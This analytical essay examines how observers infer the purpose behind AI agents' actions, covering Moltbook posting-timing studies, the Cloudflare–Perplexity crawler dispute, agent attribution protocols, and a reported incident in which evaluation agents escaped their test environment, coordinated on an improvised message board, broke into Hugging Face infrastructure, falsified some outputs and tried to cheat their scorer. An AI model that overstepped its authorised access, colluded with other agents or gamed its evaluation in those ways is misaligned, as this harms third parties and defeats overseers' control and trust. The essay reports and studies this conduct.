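Fortune (2026) quotes Wiz's Gal Nagli as concluding that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ratio of 88 to 1 only weakly supports this, because it counts registered agents, most of which never posted. On 2 February, when the site displayed about 1.6 million agents, *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* found only 20,894 that had ever posted. Someone who registered thousands of agents may have had only one active agent, or none.

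A later count suggests the opposite. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found 106,916 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) linked to Moltbook agents, and all but eight were linked to exactly one agent. They conclude that there were no bot farms. But one person can open many X accounts, and 71.1% of the linked accounts had neither a picture nor a description. Neither count shows how many people were behind the posts.

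### Irregular timing as a sign of prompting

Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* argues that it is still possible to infer whether a person directed an agent's posts. OpenClaw agents initially checked Moltbook at intervals of four hours or more. An agent acting on its own should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, but a person may tell it to post at any time and disrupt that pattern.

Li measures how regularly an account posts with the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation of the intervals between its posts divided by their mean. For example, intervals of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.63, so the CoV is 0.16. Dividing by the mean lets Li compare an agent that posts every four hours with one that posts daily. Li calls accounts with a CoV below 0.5 autonomous, those above 1.0 human-influenced, and the rest mixed.

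The data cover 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents in the site's first 14 days. Only 9,838 accounts had the five posts the method requires. Li classified 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as mixed. The human-influenced group is a majority of the classified accounts, but less than 10% of all accounts in the data.

Li then traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness, a religion called Crustafarianism and manifestos against humanity, to the accounts that first posted about them. None of these accounts counted as autonomous, and Li concludes that the stories were mostly human performances staged through agents. However, timing could classify only four of the six accounts. Four accounts drawn at random from all those classified would have a 51% chance (0.847⁴) of including no autonomous ones.

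The other evidence for this conclusion is that the themes became rarer after a shutdown of the site forced owners to reconnect their agents. Manifestos against humanity fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%. But the phrase "my human", which Moltbook's own instructions had suggested to agents, fell by almost three quarters, more than talk of consciousness, which fell by about 60%. Li attributes the decline of "my human" to a temporary disruption of the platform's suggestions. If a theme can decline for that reason, its decline doesn't show that people had been promoting it.

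### Testing the method on the shutdown

Li also uses the shutdown as the main validation of the timing method. A security breach took Moltbook offline on 31 January, and the site returned on 3 February with every agent's access key reset. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours after its return, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li infers that accounts run by people came back first, as expected if irregular timing is a sign of human control.

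The shutdown, however, makes an account look irregular. Adding one 44-hour gap, the length Li gives for the shutdown, to the five intervals above raises the CoV from 0.16 to 1.40. That would move the account from the autonomous class to the human-influenced one, although nobody had prompted it. In describing the method, Li mentions removing intervals of less than one second but does not mention the shutdown.

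A longer record doesn't solve the problem. The second row of the table shows an invented agent that posts exactly every four hours for 14 days, except during the shutdown. The last column uses a gap of 68 hours, based on the shutdown's start and end times in Li's paper (17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February).

| Posting pattern | CoV without the gap | With a 44-hour gap | With a 68-hour gap |
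|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours | 0.16 | 1.40 | 1.63 |
| Every four hours for 14 days | 0 | 1.02 | 1.56 |

The same flaw affects the validation. Accounts that posted before the shutdown and again soon afterwards have the gap in their records, while accounts that stopped before it or joined after it don't. If Li left the gap in, early returners would tend to look irregular even if nobody had prompted them. How much this matters depends on how many early posters were new accounts, which the paper doesn't report.

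The comparison's 36.9% is also hard to reconcile with the 54.8% that Li reports in the same paper as the overall share of irregular accounts, and the contrast would be smaller against 54.8%. Every returning agent needed a person to reconnect it, so an early return shows that the owner was paying attention, but not that the owner decided what the agent would post. Li even says elsewhere in the paper that agents on a heartbeat resumed before their human operators did.

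That second statement comes from an analysis of short periods. The autonomous share was 47.9% from 3 to 6 February and 39.3% from 7 to 10 February, compared with 15.3% over the full 14 days. Neither short period includes the shutdown, so the higher shares are consistent with the gap having pushed regular accounts into the human-influenced class. But accounts also tend to look more regular over short periods, which must explain part of the difference. Li found that extending the observation period from ten days to 14 lowered the autonomous share by 4.7 percentage points. Recalculating the CoV without the gap would show how much each effect contributes, and Li has published the code and derived data.

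### What a regular schedule shows

Moltbook also changed the schedule during the period that Li studied. According to *Form Without Function*, which used archived copies of the site's instructions, the heartbeat went from every four hours to every 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent with 12 four-hour intervals followed by 48 half-hour intervals would be perfectly regular before and after the change, but its overall CoV would be 1.17, so it would count as human-influenced.

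Agents also don't have to post each time they wake. If an agent wakes on a perfect schedule but posts on only a fraction *p* of those occasions, at random, its CoV over a long record is

√(1 − *p*)

An agent that posts on half of its wake-ups has a CoV of 0.71, and one that posts on a tenth of them has a CoV of 0.95. To score below 0.5, an agent must post on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups. An agent that posts only when it has something to say would therefore usually count as mixed, while one told to post every time would count as autonomous.

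An agent that posts on a regular schedule can be following a person's exact instruction. If its owner writes "post this advertisement every four hours", its CoV will be close to zero. Li's data may contain cases of this. One group of 156 posts, 64% of them from the autonomous class, was about creating units of a cryptocurrency token called CLAW. *Form Without Function* reports that 64.1% of the posts in Moltbook's largest community were automated commands to create tokens, and its example of such a command names a token called "claw". Someone probably set those agents up to create the tokens.

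Irregular timing can also come from a machine. *Form Without Function* examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end of its 40-day study, counting comments as well as posts, and found that 99 had irregular timing. It interprets this as a sign of automation, because the agents acted in rapid bursts with pauses in between. One had taken 58,995 actions with a median interval of 0.012 seconds, far too fast for a person. Li counted only posts and used different thresholds, so the two results are compatible. A high CoV could therefore reflect either occasional prompts from a person or a script that runs in bursts.

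Timing is stronger evidence when it links several accounts. In Li's first ten days of data, four accounts wrote 32.4% of all comments, almost all of them on 5 February. Two or more of the four commented on 877 posts, and the median gap between their comments on the same post was 12 seconds. Unrelated accounts would be unlikely to follow each other so closely on so many posts, so one operator probably ran all four. Their comments were more varied than those of other accounts, which is slight evidence against a single operator, but varied prompts could also explain it.

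If irregular accounts were under closer human control, they should also show other signs of it. Li compared timing with promotional wording and with features of the owner's X account, and found no significant association with either. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 in both cases. Li takes this to mean that the three signals measure different aspects of human influence, but it could equally mean that timing doesn't measure human influence very well. In favour of the timing measure, some groups of nearly identical spam posts came entirely from irregular accounts.

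*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* compared 10,659 agents with their owners' posts on X and found that agents resembled their own owners on 37 of 43 features of topic, values, emotion and style, although the correlations were weak. If many irregular accounts were people writing their own posts, excluding them should reduce the resemblance. Excluding every account with a CoV above 1.0 hardly changed the correlations, and 32 of the 37 remained significant. This is indirect evidence that few of these accounts were people posting in their own words. The evidence is weaker on whether people told agents when to post but let them do the writing.

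The resemblance between agents and their owners also appeared when the owner had written no public description for the agent. The study suggests that agents pick up their owners' interests and style through everyday use. An agent may then, without being told to, write much the same post its owner would have written, which makes it hard to call the post either autonomous or directed.

Researchers also disagree about whether the timing of posts points to human direction or autonomy. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites a finding that activity peaks during North American and European business hours, and takes this as a sign that people often trigger the posts. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* reports that posting was almost uniform around the clock, with an evenness score of 0.984 out of 1, and takes this as a sign of autonomy. Both descriptions can be true, because the score would still be 0.98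 if posting were twice as heavy in one half of the day as in the other. A daytime peak might also occur because owners switch off their computers at night, stopping any agents running on them.

### Comparing groups of accounts

Zerhoudi and colleagues, whose conjecture rules out attributing individual posts, looked for differences between groups instead. Their data consist of 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents, about half of everything posted on Moltbook in its first 12 days. They gave each agent a validation score based on five signals from the platform:

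- a verified email address (25% of the score)
- a cryptographic link to an account the owner has elsewhere, such as on X (25%)
- karma, the site's reputation score (20%)
- the ratio of followers to accounts followed (15%)
- the ratio of comments to posts (15%)

They then compared the top 40% of agents with the bottom 40%, which gave two groups of about 18,750.

| Measure | High validation | Low validation |
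|---|---|---|
| One-shot ratio (lower means more sustained activity) | 0.178 | 0.524 |
| Spread across communities | 0.740 | 0.241 |
| Burstiness (higher means less regular timing) | −0.024 | −0.329 |
| Consistency of writing style | 0.430 | 0.548 |

The high-validation group also received more upvotes, 2.71 on average compared with 1.73. With groups this large, chance is unlikely to explain any of these differences, but the way the groups were formed may explain part of them. An agent that has posted only once can't have spread its posts across communities, and it has had little chance to gain followers. Karma depends on upvotes, so the difference in upvotes isn't a fully independent check on the groups.

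A verified email address and a linked account show only that a person claimed the agent, so validation isn't evidence of autonomy. An owner who dictates every post may have completed both steps, and someone who installed an agent with its default settings and forgot about it may never have done either. The high-validation group could therefore contain more human direction than the other group. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the groups as differing in quality, not in autonomy.

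Zerhoudi and colleagues' burstiness figures also conflict with Li's interpretation of timing. If they used the usual formula, (σ − μ) / (σ + μ), where σ is the standard deviation of the intervals and μ is their mean, the group averages correspond to a CoV of roughly 0.95 for high-validation agents and 0.50 for low-validation ones. By Li's reasoning, the high-validation agents would show more signs of human prompting, but Zerhoudi and colleagues say these agents post "more spontaneously". The timing data alone can't show which interpretation is right.

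The group differences matter to anyone who trains software on agents' behaviour. Zerhoudi and colleagues trained a click model on agents' upvotes, of a type that separates the effect of an item's position from the effect of its relevance. They then replaced more and more of the high-validation agents in the training data with low-validation ones. They measured the model's predictions with AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. When low-validation agents made up half of the training data, AUC fell from 0.640 to 0.586, so the model lost nearly 40% of its advantage over guessing.

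A search engine or shop that learns from agents' clicks could therefore get worse results as the mix of agents changes, even if it can't classify any single agent. But the experiment doesn't show that human direction caused the decline, because it grouped agents by validation. Low-validation agents may simply behave differently from other agents, and a model trained on them would then predict the others less well even if their own behaviour was consistent. Training and testing a model on low-validation agents alone would help distinguish these explanations.

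### What known configurations could settle

Li partly answers a different question from Zerhoudi and colleagues. Li uses an account's whole history to judge whether a person intervened in its posting. Zerhoudi and colleagues ask whether any private instruction, even one written weeks earlier, lay behind a single post. Even a perfect timing method could show only whether a person intervened. They do disagree about what irregular timing means and whether it justifies Li's claim that attribution is tractable.

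The platform's own instructions complicate both questions. Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote its checklist and told agents not to post just because it had been a while. *Form Without Function* reports that posts per day then fell by 48%, though it had only four days of data after the change. If the new checklist caused the fall, the platform changed the behaviour of thousands of agents with a single edit, without any action by their owners. Classifying behaviour as either "autonomous" or "directed by its owner" would miss this influence from the platform.

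Collecting more posts hasn't revealed how much people control Moltbook's agents. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) gathered 61 days of data on 175,036 agents but couldn't determine whether a given agent was autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one. Researchers still lack a set of accounts whose instructions and prompts are known.

The closest to this is an experiment by Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*. They ran 13 agents of their own on Moltbook for a week, waking each about every 20 minutes. All the agents had the same checklist of instructions to read the feed, comment on three posts and write a post of their own only "if inspired". The researchers varied the agents' personality files, models and operating rules. Contributions averaged 9 words for an agent instructed to speak rarely and 261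 for one instructed to explain things. The personality files clearly shaped these contributions, though nobody dictated them. Li's method is meant to classify such agents as autonomous, but they fall between the ends of Zerhoudi and colleagues' continuum, which runs from vague guidance to exact dictation.

These agents could provide a partial test of the timing method. They ran on a schedule, so a CoV above 1.0 would be a false alarm unless it resulted from the researchers restarting a session by hand. Wilson and colleagues report the length, wording and location of the agents' contributions, but not the intervals between posts. Even if all 13 agents scored below 1.0, the method's false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. The experiment also had no agents that posted in response to live prompts, so it couldn't show how often the method detects them.

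A better experiment would vary the timing of posts separately from the source of their content. Some agents would post on a schedule, and others when a person prompted them at irregular times. Within each group, half would choose what to write and half would post text dictated by a person. If the CoV distinguished scheduled agents from prompted ones, but not agents that chose their text from those that posted dictated text, Li's method would detect only live prompting. If scheduled agents that chose their own posts often scored above 1.0, the figure of 54.8% would be weak evidence of human influence.

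Testing the five validation signals would require records from ordinary owners, because accounts that researchers set up wouldn't reflect owners' verification habits. Meta, which bought Moltbook in March, has the site's records, but these wouldn't normally include what an owner typed to an agent on a private machine. Owners could volunteer their agents' session logs, but owners who secretly dictate posts would be least likely to volunteer.

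## Case reports: incidents in which the purpose was learned from other records

Researchers studying Moltbook had no record of what owners privately told their agents. In each of the three incidents below, a company did have a record of what prompted an agent's behaviour. In two of them, enough of that record became public to change or explain what observers had concluded from the behaviour alone. In the earliest, a dispute between Cloudflare and the search company Perplexity, neither company's statement included the record.

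### Cloudflare and Perplexity

Perplexity answers questions by reading web pages and summarising them. It declares itself to websites as either PerplexityBot, a crawler that indexes pages for search, or Perplexity-User, which opens pages to answer a particular user's question. In August 2025, Corral, Singhal and colleagues, writing for Cloudflare in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, accused the company of also visiting sites without declaring itself. Some Cloudflare customers had complained that Perplexity could still access their pages after they had blocked both names and disallowed its crawlers in robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which parts of a site they may open.

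To test this, Corral and colleagues bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, asked all bots to stay away and blocked Perplexity's declared names. Perplexity still gave detailed answers when they asked what was on the domains. Cloudflare first saw visits under a declared name. After it blocked those, it saw visits from what looked like an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac, using network addresses that Perplexity doesn't list as its own. Corral and colleagues fingerprinted this second visitor and attributed 3 to 6 million requests a day to it, in addition to 20 to 25 million under the declared name. They concluded that Perplexity was crawling in secret, and Cloudflare removed it from its list of verified bots.

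Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) disputed both the purpose and the attribution of the traffic. It argued that a crawler visits millions of pages to build a database, whereas Perplexity's agents open a page only when a person asks something, use it at once, and neither store it nor train on it. It also said that the 3 to 6 million requests came from BrowserBase, a cloud browser company, and that Perplexity used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. If so, Perplexity was responsible for at most 1.5% of the traffic Cloudflare had attributed to it.

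Perplexity didn't explain in its reply how it could describe the test domains. Almost nobody else knew that these pages existed, so the test is good evidence that Perplexity obtained content from sites that had refused it. The test is much weaker evidence of crawling, because Cloudflare's staff asked the questions and the resulting visits therefore followed a live request, as Perplexity says its visits do. Visits to a test domain that nobody had asked about would have been evidence of a crawler, but Corral and colleagues don't report any.

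The test doesn't confirm the daily total either. Perplexity may have opened the test pages through BrowserBase, and Cloudflare's fingerprint may then have also matched BrowserBase's other customers. In that case, Cloudflare would have correctly attributed the test page visits to Perplexity but misattributed most of the 3 to 6 million daily requests. This explanation is unconfirmed, since Perplexity didn't say which browser had opened the test pages, and it complained that Cloudflare had not disclosed its method.

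Perplexity's internal logs could show whether a user's question preceded each visit and what happened to the page afterwards, and BrowserBase's customer records could show who ordered the disputed traffic. Without these records, outsiders have to rely on indirect signs such as timing. Visits that answer people's questions should follow their waking hours, and Akamai has looked for this daily pattern in bot traffic. Internet addresses and browser names are becoming less useful as signs. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, appears to request pages from the user's own computer, so the site receives a home internet address and the name of an ordinary browser.

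Even complete logs would not settle the whole dispute, because the companies also disagree about what a site may refuse. Perplexity points out that Google puts the user's experience ahead of robots.txt when it fetches a page at a user's request. Corral and colleagues reply that ChatGPT-User read robots.txt in the same test and stopped.

### Hugging Face before and after 21 July

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 actions and knew that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials. It called the intruder an "attacker" and an "adversary", and reported the incident to law enforcement. It did not know which model was involved and suggested no motive. It noticed that the software seemed to be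 based on a tool for security research, which later proved a useful clue. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as a shift from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations.

The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents had left their isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face because they guessed that it held solutions to the test. OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym.

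Hugging Face then published a detailed timeline that stated a motive. In the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company says it believes the whole intrusion was, from the agent's point of view, "an attempt to cheat the evaluation". The agents had opened no customer content except five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or a related test.

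The choice of datasets gave the victim some evidence of the attacker's purpose. A thief looking for valuable models or customer data would probably not have stopped at those five. But a criminal who wanted working exploits to use or sell might have chosen the same ones, and only someone who knew about OpenAI's evaluation could tell which explanation was right. Partly by accident, the two companies connected what each of them knew. According to Simon Willison's timeline, compiled from an OpenAI video, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them.

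### What the agents' reasoning added

The explanation changed again on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. An AI system tagged the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with more than one reason possible per agent.

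| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To see or learn about the program that scored the test | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work, or it was part of a division of labour | 25 |
| To reset the program they were supposed to exploit | 25 |
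| To help other agents | 21 |

About 60 agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. Agents on the message board had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. However, the paper on ExploitGym had led them to believe that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained a flag in the intended way. They were trying to find out how this check worked so that they could get round it.

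OpenAI's scorer made no such check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score". The agents already had all they needed to pass, so an analyst who knew the evaluation but assumed that the agents understood it correctly would have rejected their main motive. Because the agents' belief about the evaluation was false, an observer had to know that belief as well to infer their objective from their behaviour.

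The two reports, published on the same day, emphasize different motives. OpenAI says that the agents' attempts to look up solutions online were a primary driver of the incident, although it also describes their reasoning about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues consider the scorer the more important motive but concede that the two motives are often hard to separate, because an agent could want records of earlier attempts for either reason.

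Their figures are also less exact than they look, because the researchers did not have time to check the tags carefully and left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents involved. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. At least 7% of the transcripts contained outputs the agents falsified, though all the cases found were small tests. But the agents wrote openly about cheating and deceiving the scorer, so it seems unlikely that many of them were hiding some other motive.

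### Whose objective it was

OpenAI was both the user and the operator, and it wanted to measure what the models could do. It instructed each agent to exploit one specific flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Breaking into Hugging Face therefore served neither the purpose of the test nor the assigned task. The agents generally knew this. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

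Much of the behaviour makes sense as a way to get a passing score. OpenAI calls it reward hacking, and found that this kind of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. The test also encouraged cheating, because an agent that rarely gives up will eventually consider other ways to pass a task it cannot solve honestly. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

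However, the goal of a passing score doesn't explain why some agents deliberately ruined their own attempts in order to learn something that would help others. Several thought they had already spoiled their chances and so had little to lose, but others gave up large remaining budgets or shared discoveries that were no use for their own task. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as an extension of its training of agents to work in teams. If that training also explains why agents helped each other, then their helpfulness is a tendency of the model that nobody asked for in this test.

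Other agents supplied objectives too. In one case described by OpenAI, an agent stopped because it thought that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. The action was part of another agent's wider plan. It came neither purely from the first agent's own reasoning nor from a human instruction, so there is no good way to classify how autonomous it was.

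How inclined the model was to break into computers depended heavily on its configuration. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt. It would therefore also be too simple to say that the model had its own objective of breaking into computers. Hugging Face could see neither the model nor its configuration.

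The purpose of some earlier activity is still disputed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story from September, reports that the researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found signs that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them from 13 May. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for a way into the network, though they found no sign of a breach. OpenAI had disclosed that an agent stole a credential on 13 May to open a biology-related file, which suggests a narrower purpose. Wijk and colleagues' investigation covered only the period from 26 June, so it can't settle the question, but the agents' reasoning from May might if OpenAI still has it.

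Knowing the purpose of the July intrusion hasn't settled who should be held responsible for it. Schneier asks why prosecutors aren't charging OpenAI under the US computer crime law, and compares the incident with the Morris worm, an experimental program that also escaped its author's control.

### The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported

According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for espionage against about thirty targets, in a campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. As the model's provider, Anthropic could see the prompts, but the operators presented their requests as legitimate work and did not state the wider plan that the requests served.

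This is the reverse of the Hugging Face case, in which OpenAI had given its agents a legitimate task and their reasoning revealed that they were pursuing something else. The spies had given their agent a false account of its task, so its reasoning could have been sincere and still misled anyone who read it. A company testing its own server could send the same request as a spy claiming to work for that company.

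A provider can look across a customer's requests and count the unrelated organisations they involve. Thirty would be odd for someone who claims to be testing an employer's systems, but not for a security firm with thirty clients. If the customer claimed to be such a firm, the provider would need evidence from outside its own logs, such as confirmation from the supposed clients. Even proof of espionage wouldn't show who ordered it, and Chocron and colleagues still describe the group's link to the Chinese state as suspected.

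An operator can also divide the work between providers. Chocron and colleagues mention a person who used both Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies. Anthropic and OpenAI would each have received only the requests sent to their own models.

Providers can also mistake legitimate work for an attack. When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to analyse the record of the July intrusion, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own machines. The safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers, even though the providers had the full text of the requests.

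### Signatures, declared purposes and payment mandates

If behaviour and even prompts can mislead, an observer may want a separate record of who sent an agent and why. Under Web Bot Auth, an agent's operator publishes the keys that a website needs to check the agent's signatures. Corral and colleagues report that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way.

Signatures would have helped only a little in the dispute with Perplexity. They could have proved that a request came from Perplexity, but an unsigned request could still have come from anyone. A signature may also fail to identify who rented a browser. Cloudflare publishes the keys for its own cloud browser service, so a signature from that service identifies Cloudflare, not the customer. If BrowserBase had signed the disputed traffic this way, Cloudflare and Perplexity could have agreed that it came from BrowserBase and still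 disagreed about who ordered it. Nobody would expect agents that had left a test environment without permission to sign their requests.

How much privacy users lose depends on how many of them share a key. A key used for millions of people identifies only the company that runs their agents. If every user had a separate key, any two sites could compare logs and find out that the same person's agent had visited both, even if that person had deleted all cookies.

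A signature can come with a declared purpose. Corral and colleagues ask operators to state publicly what each bot is for and to use a separate bot for each activity. A site has to trust these statements unless it can test them. For example, to check Perplexity's claim that it doesn't store pages, a site could publish an invented fact, ask Perplexity about it, delete it, and ask again a few weeks later. If the answer still contained the fact, somebody must have kept a copy. If it didn't, the claim would be more credible but not proved, because a company can store a page without using it in its answers.

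A broad declaration of purpose, such as "fetching a page for a user", reveals little about that user. A more precise one would be more useful to the site but more intrusive for the user. If each agent told a health website why it had come, the site's operators would know which users were asking about their own depression.

For purchases, a payment mandate can be more specific. This is a signed record in which a user authorises an agent to buy something within certain limits, such as a coffee grinder for up to $150. It is better evidence of the user's request than any sequence of clicks, because the shop can check the signature and hold the user to the agreement. But the shop still has to trust that the signer rightfully owns the account, and the mandate may not show why the user wants the item, since a reseller and someone buying a present could truthfully sign the same one. A mandate can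 also weaken the buyer's position if the shop can read the limit, because the shop then knows it could charge $149.

### Linking a session to an account

The records discussed so far depend on the operator's cooperation. Account attribution aims to work without it by linking an observed agent to the account that paid for its model. Chocron and colleagues start from the problem that neither the victim nor the model's provider can make this link alone. The victim sees what the agent does but not which account is behind it, while the provider sees the account and the model's input but not what the agent does elsewhere.

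Their protocol connects the two with a canary, a distinctive piece of content that the agent will read and pass on to its model. It has four steps:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places the canary where the agent is likely to find it.
2. It notes when the agent reads the canary and sends the canary and a narrow time window to each participating provider.
3. Each provider searches its logs for sessions in that window whose input contained the canary.
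4. The provider ranks the matching sessions. It can then act against the account itself or give the result to the investigators.

The simplest canary is a unique string, such as an invented reference number in a support message. This works if the text reaches the model unchanged, but an agent's software may summarise a page first and lose the number. For such cases, and for operators who try to avoid tracing, Chocron and colleagues use properties of the content that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood or the purpose and layout of a page. They choose properties that the agent needs for its task, so removing them would make the agent less effective.

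Other sessions may also have an angry caller, so the provider looks for a combination of properties. Suppose each property occurs by chance in 10% of ordinary sessions, independently of the others, and 10,000 sessions are active during the time window. If the investigators use five properties and accept any session with at least four, they should expect between four and five innocent matches. With nine properties and a minimum of seven, they should expect about 0.03. The actual numbers would be higher because real properties tend to occur together. For example, an angry caller is more likely to interrupt and to complain about a refund.

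Chocron and colleagues tested the method on conversations, on web pages collected by a scraping agent, and on an agent solving 15 practice hacking challenges. They report near-perfect detection of unique strings when the operator wasn't trying to remove them, and say that combinations of properties still worked when the operator was. They could measure false matches less precisely for the hacking challenges, where they had only 300 unmarked sessions, than for conversations and web pages, where they had roughly 200,000 unmarked examples of each. Even if none of the 300 sessions matched by mistake, the true error rate could be as high as 1%, or 100 innocent sessions in a window of 10,000. The conversations were also written by a small language model, and real ones may be less tidy.

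The protocol depends on providers that keep searchable logs, answer honestly and don't warn the account holder, and it doesn't cover operators who run a model on their own machines. An empty result could therefore mean that the model is self-hosted, that its provider doesn't take part, or that the agent's software removed the canary. Before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face couldn't tell whether the intruder's model was hosted or downloadable, so it wouldn't have known whether a search could succeed. OpenAI would also have had to search the logs of its internal tests, since no customer's account was behind the attack.

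Identifying the account that ran an agent does not by itself reveal the agent's purpose either. The account may belong to a platform that runs agents for thousands of users, and investigators would then have to ask the platform who made the request. If the log contains the prompts, investigators can read the system prompt and the user's request, which would be enough to establish the purpose in many ordinary cases. It would not have been enough in the espionage case, because the prompts themselves were misleading.

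In Chocron and colleagues' design, the search takes place inside the provider's systems, and the investigators don't see unrelated sessions. But the provider has to keep everyone's inputs for some time and scan every session in the window. For some canaries, this includes scanning for signs of people's emotions. A false match could lead someone to review an innocent customer's session. Such a search may be proportionate after a break-in, but a shop that only wanted to know why an agent had looked at its prices would have no good reason to request one. Under the protocol, providers should refuse requests that lack a legitimate basis.

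The agents' transcripts changed the explanation of the Hugging Face intrusion. They are the most revealing and most intrusive of these records, and they are expensive to interpret. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits. OpenAI could show them the raw reasoning without exposing any customers because the agents were taking a test. A shopping agent's transcript, by contrast, could contain the buyer's request and budget, and anything the agent had read in the buyer's email.
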